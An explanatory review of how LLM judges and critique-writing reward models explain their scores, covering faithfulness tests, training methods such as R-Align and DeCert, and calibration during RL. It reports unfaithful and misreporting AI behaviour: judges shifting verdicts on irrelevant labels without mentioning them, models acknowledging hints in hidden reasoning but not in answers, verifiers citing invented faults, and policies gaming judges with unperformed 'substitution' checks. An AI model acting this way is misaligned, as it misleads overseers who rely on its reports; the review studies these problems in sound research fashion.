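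Being able to predict a score from the critique doesn't show that the critique influenced it. Anyone could predict a low score from the critique of the x = 6 solution, even though the marker caused that score. A failed prediction is more informative. When the Critique-out-Loud model gave the lower score to the solution that its critique called the only valid one, something other than the critique's stated conclusion must have determined the ranking.

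### Adding an irrelevant cue

In the final test, the developer adds a cue to the judge's input and measures its effect. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached made-up labels, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", to pairs of answers, then switched the labels. They measured how much the verdicts changed and how often the judge's stated reason mentioned the label. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

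On the factual pairs, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", and never mentioned the label. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on the creative pairs and never mentioned the label either. Two open models did sometimes mention the date on the factual pairs. Gemma-3-27B shifted by 37 points and mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons, while Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned it in 57%. On the creative pairs, their shifts were nearly as large, but the mention rates fell to 0% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found that judges' explanations often leave out such cues.

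A judge doesn't need to mention a label that had no effect on a particular verdict, so the right rate of mentions is well below 100%, though still far above zero for a judge that shifts by 71 points. A bigger limitation is that the judges gave their verdicts before their reasons. A reward model that critiques first might do better.

Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation that doesn't mention a cue isn't necessarily unfaithful. In one of their tests, the prompt included a hint that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The three small models often switched to that answer, and in at least 80% of those cases their reasoning didn't mention the hint. But moving such reasoning to a prompt without the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and dataset, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning it. Similarly, a "new"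 label could lead a judge to write that an answer is more up to date, and that sentence could then raise the score.

They also argue that short explanations are bound to be incomplete, and show that taking more samples makes a mention more likely. With 16 samples, the chance of at least one mention of the professor was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two small models. These rates are rough, because the model that detected mentions had a precision of only 36%. They are right about what the test can prove, but this does little to help someone who reads one critique and doesn't learn from it that changing a label would have changed the score.

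### "Faithful or Fabricated?"

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied whether labels also change a judge's explanations. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries of the same document. The summaries in each pair were so similar that one person called 94 of 100 sampled pairs ties, and another called 92 ties. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program. The researchers hid the labels, showed them, reversed them, or replaced them with meaningless badges.

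The experiment compared three formats. In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict and then a brief explanation. The second format adds four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes with quotations, scores the summaries from those notes, and then gives a verdict. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B preferred summary 1, preferred summary 2 or declared a tie in 1,000 comparisons.

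| Format | No labels | Labels shown | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then explanation | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| Four criteria | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Evidence first | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts in the first two formats, but the judge wasn't simply favouring whichever summary had the language-model label. If it were, reversing the labels should have made it favour summary 2. It still preferred summary 1, and with the four criteria the counts hardly changed. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than which summary had which label.

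In another test, the researchers first showed the judges reversed labels and then revealed the true ones. Baseline judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, and evidence-first judges in 5% to 22%. The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to accept because, under the paper's formula, it would make the two texts nearly opposite in meaning, though both explain the same verdict on the same summaries. It may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

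The evidence-first result looks good, but the judge declared a tie in more than 90% of cases. Ties were usually right here, and labels have little chance to sway a judge that nearly always declares one. The experiment doesn't show whether the format would resist labels when one summary is better. The printed prompt also still includes both summaries at the scoring stage, so the judge can still score from them directly, and only an instruction tells it to use its notes instead. The paper covers only summarisation and gives no confidence intervals.

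Its target, stability under irrelevant labels, also differs from faithfulness. If a judge preferred a summary because of its label and said so, it would fail on stability, but its explanation would be accurate. A judge that ignored every label could still give reasons unrelated to its verdict.

### Faults a model detects but does not state

A critique may leave out a fault that lowered the score. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, introduced a way to measure this at OpenAI. They trained one model to answer questions, to estimate whether an answer contained a flaw, and to write critiques. For each question, the model wrote two answers, and the team chose between them in two ways:

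- by detection, keeping the answer that the model considered less likely to contain a flaw
- by critique, having a person check the model's critique of each answer and keeping the answer with the less serious valid fault

If using detection to choose answers gives better results than using critiques, the model has information about faults that its critiques don't convey. This was the case for summaries and for logic puzzles in which the critique had to name an unsatisfied condition. Using critiques gave better results for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but for summaries the gap between the two methods stayed about the same at every size.

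The comparison favours critiques because a person filters out the invalid ones, so a negative gap doesn't prove that the model states everything it detects. A positive gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific fault, either. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the detector might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have problems. A score based on that guess could be accurate, but a critique listing faults in the summary would not explain it.

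The critiques were still useful. People who saw them found a planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who worked alone. A critique can therefore be true and help a reader but omit part of what the score reflects.

Later studies compare a judge's verdict with what researchers can read from its activations. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same models' activations reached 84.6%.

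Much of that gap could come from length, since always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this set. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. So the judges encoded some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. On JudgeBench, the probe reached 54.8% and the verdicts 54.5%, so the judges seem to have lacked that information there, at least in a form a simple probe can find. Probes also did not help on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

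Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that a probe can read the information, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge actually used the information to reach it. They have evidence for only the first two. Their comparison also leaves out critiques, so it doesn't show whether the judges could have put the missing information into words.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) also finds that a model's judgment can remain readable inside the network when its stated verdict changes, though the required answer format can disturb an ordinary probe too. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces part of the inconsistency between formats to how the model turns a shared internal evaluation into an output token. If different output formats use that evaluation differently, a critique and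 a score may well do so too, in which case we couldn't reliably infer one from the other.

### Long reasoning and a short critique

Many recent judges reason at length and then output a critique of a few sentences. A reader who sees only the critique has to trust that it reflects the reasoning and that the reasoning reflects what drives the score.

A short final text can omit an influence that the model's reasoning mentions almost every time. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave reasoning models questions with hints and checked where they acknowledged the hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its published answers. The figures were 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A critique might leave out less, because these models were answering questions and had not been asked to justify a score.

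Evidence on the link between the reasoning and the answer is more mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. If that holds for reward models, reasoning would explain verdicts on maths and code, where it clearly improves accuracy, better than verdicts on chat. The influence of the reasoning can also depend heavily on the input, even for one model. Zaman and Srivastava took cases where a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning hadn't mentioned the hint, and replaced the reasoning with three dots. For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, this changed the answer in up to 72% of cases with one kind of hint, but in hardly any with another, except for Qwen3-32B on one dataset.

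When the model also writes long reasoning, deleting a claim from the critique may not change the score, because the readout can still use the same claim in the reasoning. The developer has to edit both texts together, then each one separately, to see which affects the score. An outside auditor who can't see the reasoning can only change the answer, add cues and predict the score from the critique.

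### Does the critique explain how sure the score is?

Most of the evidence above comes from prompted judges and from models that answer questions. Researchers have run these tests much less often on reward models trained to write critiques, and the tests mostly cover explanations of the verdict, such as why an answer passed or failed, or why A beat B. A calibrated score also indicates how certain the model is. If one answer scores 0.95 and another 0.70, the critiques should explain the difference, perhaps by pointing to a step in the second answer that the model couldn't confirm, but researchers have largely not measured whether they do.

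There is reason to doubt that a critique explains the score. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or decline, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earned 1 point and declining earned 0. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure (10/11). On a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% and still answered nearly everything. At penalties of 10 or more, its choices matched the best policy for its own stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence made almost no difference. If a model's stated confidence has so little to do with its decision, the doubt it expresses in a critique may have as little to do with the score.

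Training separately for faithful reasoning and for calibration would not close this gap. *ReFIne* (2025) treats them as two goals, and a model could meet both even if its reasoning explained only its answer and some other signal determined its confidence.

Calibrating scores can make critiques explain them less well. If a score is the average over several critiques, no single critique explains it. If a fitted correction then lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, the change is based on the judge's record on other answers, which a critique of this answer can't contain.

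The existing tests would need only small changes. A reader could try to tell from the critiques alone which of two accepted answers scored 0.95 and which scored 0.70. A developer could delete the sentence that expresses doubt and see whether the 0.70 score rises. The developer could also check where the errors are in wrong answers that scored 0.70. If the critiques give the real reason for the doubt, the errors should usually be in the steps that the critiques questioned.

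## Training critiques that support the score

Training a reward model only on correct verdicts can make its critiques worse even while its verdicts stay accurate. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared models' critiques with the reasons human reviewers gave for preferring one answer to another. It defines a critique's rationale consistency as the share of those human reasons that the critique recovers. Outcome-only training lowered average rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. Yet during training the model's verdicts were right about as often as those of a second model that also learned from the human reasons.

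Outcome-only training also changed the type of reason the model gave. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model also wrote more remarks such as "the code has a logical error" without saying where the error was. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because careful checking raises the chance of a correct verdict too little for the reward to favour it. The increase in pure praise overlaps with the drop in matches with human reasons, because the team's instructions for preparing the human reasons kept only points about problems, which pure praise rarely matches. The paper calls the result "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model hiding its goals from its developers, but nothing in these experiments involves hiding.

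A second team found the same decline in one of two models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with a critique that missed the decisive reason. For Qwen3-14B, outcome-only training raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3, and by about nine points on each of two other test sets. For Qwen3-8B, the share barely changed (45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3). Outcome-only training therefore doesn't always make critiques worse, but it didn't clearly improve them in either study.

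### Rewarding the reasons that people gave

Wang and colleagues address this problem by rewarding the reward model for its reasons as well as its verdict. A language model first splits the reviewers' free-text explanations into single reasons, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. The reward model must list its reasons in order of importance before it gives a verdict. Another language model then rates how well each of these reasons matches each human reason, and a program picks the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Because each reason can match only once, a broad remark like "A ignores the instructions" can't get credit for matching three specific faults.

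In one example, a user wants ads for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Reviewers preferred answer B and made four points: A left out the name Tips, A used hashtags, A went over 100 characters, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because B had the heading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled its options, none of which matched the reviewers' points. The larger o3 chose B too and matched three of the points, missing only the hashtags. Overall, the two models' verdicts are about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower.

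The training reward multiplies the quality of the reasons by the correctness of the verdict:

reward = (1/H) · Σ P(k) · hit(k), if the verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise

H is the number of human reasons, hit(k) is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and P(k) is the share of the model's first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match. Then P(1) is 1 and P(3) is 2/3, so the reward for a correct verdict is (1 + 0.667) / 4, or 0.42. If the model's fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, the reward would be (0.25 + 0.4) / 4, or 0.16. This difference encourages the model to put the important reasons first. The reward is 0 if no reasons match or the verdict is wrong.

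This gives GRPO a training signal even when every judgment in a group has the correct verdict, because their reasons still receive different rewards. But the formula doesn't penalize reasons listed after the last match, so the model in the example gets 0.42 whether it stops at its third reason or adds ten false ones. Wang and colleagues keep the list at a fixed length when they measure consistency, but not during training.

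With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the starting model, the method reached 87.1% accuracy on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for outcome-only training. With Qwen3-14B, the gains were 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench. The larger model's gain on JudgeBench amounts to 22 of 350 pairs, and 8 of those 22 are among only 42 coding questions. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. On creative writing it ended at 0.25, about where it started, so there the method mostly prevented the decline. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons.

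The team also trained a policy with each reward model and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2, a set of demanding requests. On creative writing, the score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the outcome-only reward model and to 69.1% with the new one. On the other requests, it rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2%, respectively, but the confidence intervals of the last two figures overlap.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for its reasons, its verdicts began to contradict them. Learning which faults people mention evidently doesn't teach a model to base its verdict on those faults.

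### Making a few human critiques go further

Matching critiques against human reasons requires a human explanation for every training comparison, but most datasets have only verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* presents RM-NLHF, which extends a limited set of human critiques to the rest of the data. Its developers estimate that 20% to 30% of the correct verdicts from leading models come with flawed critiques.

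In RM-NLHF, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main points match those of a human critique well enough (an F1 above 0.5). The developers chose this comparison after a test on 49 hand-labelled critiques. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether a critique was sound, its answers matched their labels 49% of the time. When it compared the critique's main points with the human ones, agreement rose to 86%. When the developers rewarded recall alone, the reward model learned to list far too many points. Even with F1, long training led it to repeat the same point, so they instructed the model making the comparison to check for repetition.

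A second network called MetaRM predicts the reward for comparisons without a human critique, using the prompt, the two answers and the reward model's critique. It learns from the comparisons that do have human critiques. As training changes how the reward model writes, a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate, so the developers update it on fresh critiques at every step. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed was worse than never giving it.

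In a comparison with the same 7-billion-parameter model and data, the bonus raised average accuracy over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second figure, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

EnGRICH, from October 2026, retains more of what the human critiques contain. Li and colleagues train one model to write a list of key points that a good critique of a given comparison should cover, and another to label each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the quality of the critique is

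q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers three of five key points, omits one and gets one wrong, q is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If it omitted both of the remaining points, q would be 0.75, and if it got both wrong, q would be 0.60. Misstating a key point therefore lowers q more than omitting it, but false statements about anything else don't affect q. The reward for a correct verdict is 1 plus a multiple of q.

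The labels also help when every sampled judgment in a group has the wrong verdict, which would give GRPO no learning signal. The reward model then revises one of these judgments using the key points and their labels, but not the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original.

The model that writes the key points also continues training during this stage. On the 48,000 comparisons without a human critique, four-fifths of the data, it gets a higher reward if critiques with correct verdicts score higher against its key points than critiques with wrong ones. Verdicts therefore again determine which key points are reinforced. The human critiques influence these key points only through the model's earlier training and its continued training on the other 12,000 comparisons.

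Across seven test sets, EnGRICH averaged 69.2% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 65.9% for outcome-only training, and 70.3% with Gemma3-12B, compared with 67.4%. On Gemma3-12B, removing q from the reward raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%.

Li and colleagues also retrained two rival methods. RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% and 67.2%, about level with outcome-only training. Training on rationale consistency averaged 65.9% and 66.6%, which was no gain. This method was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, while the others had 60,000, but a developer with the same data would face the same limit. Wang and colleagues found their large gains when both models trained on the same fully annotated data.

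### Reference critiques written by another model

R-Align largely avoids the need for human critiques by having Gemini 3 Pro write a reference critique for each comparison. The reward model gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and a judging model finds that its critique includes the decisive reasons in the reference, and 0 otherwise. A critique fails if it focuses on tone when the reference identifies a calculation error, or if it only notes that one answer is more detailed.

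For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of several human reviewers. For the other training data, it received the labeled verdict and had to justify it, so those reference critiques are after-the-fact explanations. Its instructions were to cite tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference between the answers. If people chose an answer for no good reason, or the label is wrong, Gemini still writes a justification and the reward model learns to reproduce it.

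When Qwen3-14B was trained only on outcomes, 46.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with a mismatched critique. R-Align reduced that share to 29.2%. It also raised verdict accuracy from 75.5% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3 and from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2. Policies trained with the R-Align reward model averaged 61.7 over eight tests, compared with 59.4 for policies trained with the outcome-only model.

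Lai and colleagues also argue that critique quality predicts how well a reward model will train a policy. Across seven reward models, the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and a matching critique correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' results, depending on the test set. Verdict accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that contrast comes from one model, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model. Its verdicts were about as accurate as the others', but the policy trained with it got much worse. Among the other six models, verdict accuracy is also a useful predictor, though a weaker one than the combined measure. The paper's figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure.

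### Checking a critique without a reference

A critique can resemble a reference and still contain unsupported claims. DeCert, another method from October 2026, therefore uses no reference critique. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, treat a critique as an argument for a verdict and rate it on three properties, each from 0 to 1:

- Soundness: the answers support the critique's statements, and its conclusions follow from them. A conclusion gets no higher a rating than its weakest premise.
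- Coverage: the critique addresses the important differences between the answers. GPT-4o mini lists up to six of these without seeing any critique.
- Decision support: the comparisons that the critique establishes are enough to justify its verdict.

Decision support works by assuming the worst about whatever the critique leaves open. For code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a critique chooses A and establishes that A is better on correctness and instructions, but doesn't settle the other two. The criteria in favour of the verdict add up to 0.65 and the open ones to 0.35, so

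decision support = ½ · (1 + 0.65 − 0.35) = 0.65

A value above one half means that A would win even if B were better on everything the critique left open. If the critique had established only correctness, the value would be ½ · (1 + 0.40 − 0.60) = 0.40, which is too low to show that A would win.

Overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three ratings, so a critique with ratings of 1, 1 and 0 gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67. Sun and colleagues tested this measure by editing 2,000 judgments. Quality fell noticeably in 89.5% of cases when they replaced real evidence with invented details, in 92.0% when they reversed the verdict, and in 67.4% when they deleted important reasons. It also fell in 16.5% to 20.5% of cases after edits that were meant to be harmless.

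#### Pairs with the same correct verdict

DeCert uses these ratings to choose training pairs for direct preference optimisation, rather than as rewards in GRPO. For each comparison, GPT-4o writes three judgments and Qwen3-8B writes five. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, DeCert pairs the best judgment with the worst, ranking every correct verdict above every wrong one. If all eight are right, it pairs the judgment with the best critique against the one with the worst, provided their quality differs by more than 0.25. Outcome-only training would learn nothing from these comparisons. Direct preference optimisation then makes the better judgment of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs, both verdicts are correct.

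In one such pair, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B converts metres per second to metres per hour by dividing by 3,600 when it should multiply, and arrives at about five minutes. Both judgments choose A, so outcome-only training would have given both the full reward. One judgment identifies the conversion error and is rated 0.944 for soundness and 0.981 for overall quality. The other accepts "about 5 minutes" as factually correct and prefers A mainly for its presentation. It is rated 0.232 for soundness and 0.488 for overall quality.

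With outcome-only training, Llama-3.1-8B judged 46.7% of RM-Bench comparisons correctly in both orders. Adding the same-verdict pairs raised this to 52.9%. A possible confound is that many of these pairs may contrast a critique by GPT-4o with one by the much smaller Qwen model, in which case training would also teach GPT-4o's style.

The full method had an accuracy of 76.2% on RM-Bench with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.5% for outcome-only training on the same data. On JudgeBench, where a pair counted as correct only if it was judged correctly in both orders, it scored 52.0%, compared with 48.3%. The share of reasons with conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The share that claimed one answer was more correct without giving evidence fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%.

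### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

In mathematics, a critique often points to a specific error that a reader can check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first the verifier's reward depended only on the format and on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it had invented the problems it listed.

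The team then trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts had rated a set of the verifier's analyses on the same three-level scale, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The new reward is a product:

reward = format · (1 − |score − expert's score|) · meta-verifier's rating

If an expert and the verifier both give a proof 0.5, but the verifier cites faults that don't exist, a rating of 0 from the meta-verifier reduces the verifier's reward from 1 to 0. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and this measurement, so some of the increase may come from critiques that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

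Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier votes several times on every analysis that reports a problem. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no reported problem, it gets a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in the team's spot checks.

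This approach suits proofs because an argument either has a gap or doesn't. The claim that a condolence message sounds cold is much harder to check, so methods for general comparisons rely on reasons given by people or on another model's assessment.

### What each method needs

The figures below compare each method with outcome-only training from the same paper. The studies use different models, data and scoring rules, so the gains are not comparable between rows.

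| Method | What it compares the critique with | What it needs | Verdict accuracy, outcome-only → new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | human reasons | a human explanation for every comparison | RM-Bench 84.9 → 87.1, JudgeBench 75.7 → 82.0 |
| RM-NLHF | human critiques, or MetaRM's prediction | some human critiques; training steps take 17% to 26% longer | seven-test average 61.6 → 63.4 |
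| EnGRICH | key points written by a trained model | 12,000 human critiques; training costs similar to RM-NLHF | seven-test average 65.9 → 69.2 and 67.4 → 70.3 |
| R-Align | a reference by Gemini 3 Pro | a reference for every comparison and a 120-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench 2 88.1 → 92.0 |
| DeCert | the answers and a list of issues by GPT-4o mini | verdict labels only; four GPUs | RM-Bench 73.5 → 76.2, JudgeBench 48.3 → 52.0 |

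For a developer with few human critiques, EnGRICH has the strongest evidence because it tested two competing methods on the same models as its own, although no outside team has repeated the comparison. DeCert takes the fewest resources to try. The table omits DeepSeekMath-V2 because its meta-verifier was meant only to improve the critiques and did not change accuracy.

### Valid critiques that differ from the reference

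These rewards can score a sound critique too low, because two sound critiques can prefer the same answer for different reasons. In the Tips example, o3 lost a quarter of its possible marks for not objecting to hashtags, though whether hashtags are a flaw is arguably a matter of taste. Under R-Align or the rationale-consistency reward, a correct verdict with a valid but unlisted reason can receive no reward, the same as a wrong verdict. The problem is less severe under RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, where a correct verdict always receives at least 1.

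Lai and colleagues accept in principle the objection that different reasons can be equally good, but think it matters little in practice. They point out that strong models usually name the same decisive reasons as the reference critique. On HelpSteer3, only 11.7% of GPT-5's correct verdicts (with thinking on) and 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's came with a critique that didn't match the reference. If many different reasons were equally good, these models should have differed from the reference more often.

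This reply shows that strong models agree with a reference written by another strong model. They agree much less with people. Even the best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The gap is large, although the two measures differ, since one covers the decisive reasons and the other covers all of them. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of those reasons a second group of reviewers would have named.

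Sun and colleagues drop the reference in response to the objection, but their coverage rating still depends on a list of issues from GPT-4o mini. On 500 comparisons that people had annotated, GPT-4o mini found only 29% of the issues people had raised, and GPT-4o found 30%. A critique that raises one of the missing issues gets no credit for it, so it may be rated lower than a critique that covers only the listed issues.

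Some evidence suggests that DeCert's ratings capture more than the preferences of the models behind them. On the benchmark built from HelpSteer3's human reasons, training raised the score for how well the model's reasons matched the human ones from 0.206 to 0.262, though training used no human reasons. Training without the same-verdict pairs raised the score only to 0.221.

### Do the trained reasons cause the verdict?

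All these methods reward critiques for being true, matching human reasons or justifying the verdict, but none requires the critique to influence the verdict. A reward model could choose an answer because it is longer, list real faults in the other one, and often earn a high reward. The experiment that rewarded only reasons shows that a model's verdict doesn't always follow from its reasons.

Higher verdict accuracy doesn't show that a model's critiques support its scores. Better reasons may lead to better verdicts, but training on critiques can also improve a model's judgment directly, as it did for Yang and colleagues' image-editing reward model.

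Sun and colleagues come closest to testing whether the critique influences the verdict. They made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 comparisons so that an important issue changed, then checked whether the critique's assessment of that issue changed too. With Llama-3.1-8B, it did in 64.5% of cases before DeCert training and 88.9% after. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 87.2% and 93.4%. The critiques therefore depend more closely on the answers after training. But an edit to the answer can change both the critique and the verdict without the critique affecting the verdict, and Sun and colleagues state that their results don't show that the critiques reflect how the model decides.

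Training also made verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, an influence that critiques rarely mention. On HelpSteer3, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 61.2% to 74.2% for the Llama model and from 67.9% to 81.4% for the Qwen model. This rules out some bad explanations of the verdict, but to confirm the explanation given in the critique, a developer would still have to edit or swap critiques and see whether the verdict changes to match.

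### Most of these models give no score to calibrate

Rationale consistency, RM-NLHF, EnGRICH, R-Align and DeCert all train models to choose between two answers. When R-Align's judge trains a policy, for example, the policy earns +1 if its answer beats a fixed reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. None of these models scores an answer on its own, so the results can't show whether better critiques lead to better calibrated scores. A developer could use the probability of the verdict token as a measure of confidence, but a persuasive critique may push that probability even closer to 0 or 1.

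DeepSeekMath-V2 scores single proofs, but its reward has the same weakness as DeepSeek-GRM's rule for single answers. If the verifier estimates a 60% chance that an expert would give a proof 1 and a 40% chance of 0, it maximizes its expected reward by outputting 1 instead of the expected score of 0.6, provided the meta-verifier's rating is the same either way.

The methods that multiply by verdict correctness could also train a model to state calibrated confidence, but the calibration penalty would have to stay outside the product so that it applies to wrong verdicts too. Inside the product, the penalty would drop to zero whenever the verdict was wrong. The model would then lose no reward for overconfidence in wrong verdicts, and the best confidence to state would always be 100%.

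## Using scores and critiques to improve another model

A reward model can be well calibrated when training starts and badly calibrated a few hundred steps later, even if it hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the reward model overrates.

In this invented example, a judge gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 of a policy's answers, and 90% of them are correct. Of these answers, 900 are ordinary worked solutions, and 855 of those (95%) are correct. The other 100 end with "Substituting back confirms the result", although the policy never did the substitution, and only 45 of those are correct. The judge is calibrated at 0.9 only because such answers are rare. But answers with this ending also get 0.9 on problems that the policy can't solve, so training makes the ending more common. Once half of the answers scored 0.9 end this way, only 70% of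 the answers with that score are correct, even though the average reward may well have risen.

Best-of-N selection has a milder form of the same problem, because overrated answers are more common among the answers it selects than among all the answers the policy writes. Scores that are calibrated across all the answers may not be calibrated for the selected ones.

### Checking the reward during training

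A developer can catch this with a routine check, repeated as the policy changes:

1. Draw a random sample of the policy's latest answers, using the same prompts and sampling temperature as in training.
2. Label them without the reward model, using an answer key, hidden tests or experts.
3. Recompute the ECE, Brier score and AUROC, both overall and separately for easy and hard prompts.
4. Compare the average reward with the share of correct answers, and see whether the gap has grown since the last check.
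5. If the scores have shifted but still rank answers well, refit the correction. If correct answers no longer outscore wrong ones to the same prompt, stop, go back to an earlier version of the policy and retrain the reward model on the new answers.

If 75% of 400 labelled answers are correct, the standard error of that percentage is about 2 points, so a 5-point gap between reward and accuracy is probably real. With 100 answers, the standard error is about 4 points, and the same gap could be chance.

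Refitting may not improve the policy much. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, so if the judge overrates all eight answers to a prompt by 0.2, the advantages don't change. Miscalibration misdirects training when it affects some answers to a prompt more than others, as in the substitution example. The overall level of the scores matters more for monitoring, fixed thresholds and combining the score with other rewards.

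### A calibrated judge in place of the answer key

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a November 2026 study of its own judge, FuturixAI kept this kind of record throughout training. The company trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps of GRPO on 5,584 competition maths problems. The judge, which has about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and an answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct, without writing a critique or seeing the answer key. The company fitted a Platt correction on 1,024 answers by four other models and did not change it afterwards.

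Every run used the same settings except for the reward. One control based rewards on the answer key. Another assigned them at random, because earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at maths even with random rewards. A third used an ordinary judge that took its score from token probabilities and had the same base model, prompt and correction procedure. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, and each judge's ECE on the policy's answers during training.

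| Reward | MATH500 | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Coin tosses | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The gain from coin-toss rewards is within the noise, so most of the judge's 4.65-point gain must come from what it rewards. The 95% interval for the judge's gain minus the answer key's gain runs from −1.75 to +1.5 points.

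The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to write answers that the judge overrates. Its answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average with the judge, and to 1,049 with the answer key, which doesn't reward length. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy was exploiting a preference for longer answers. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and a longer one would give the policy more time to find the judge's weaknesses.

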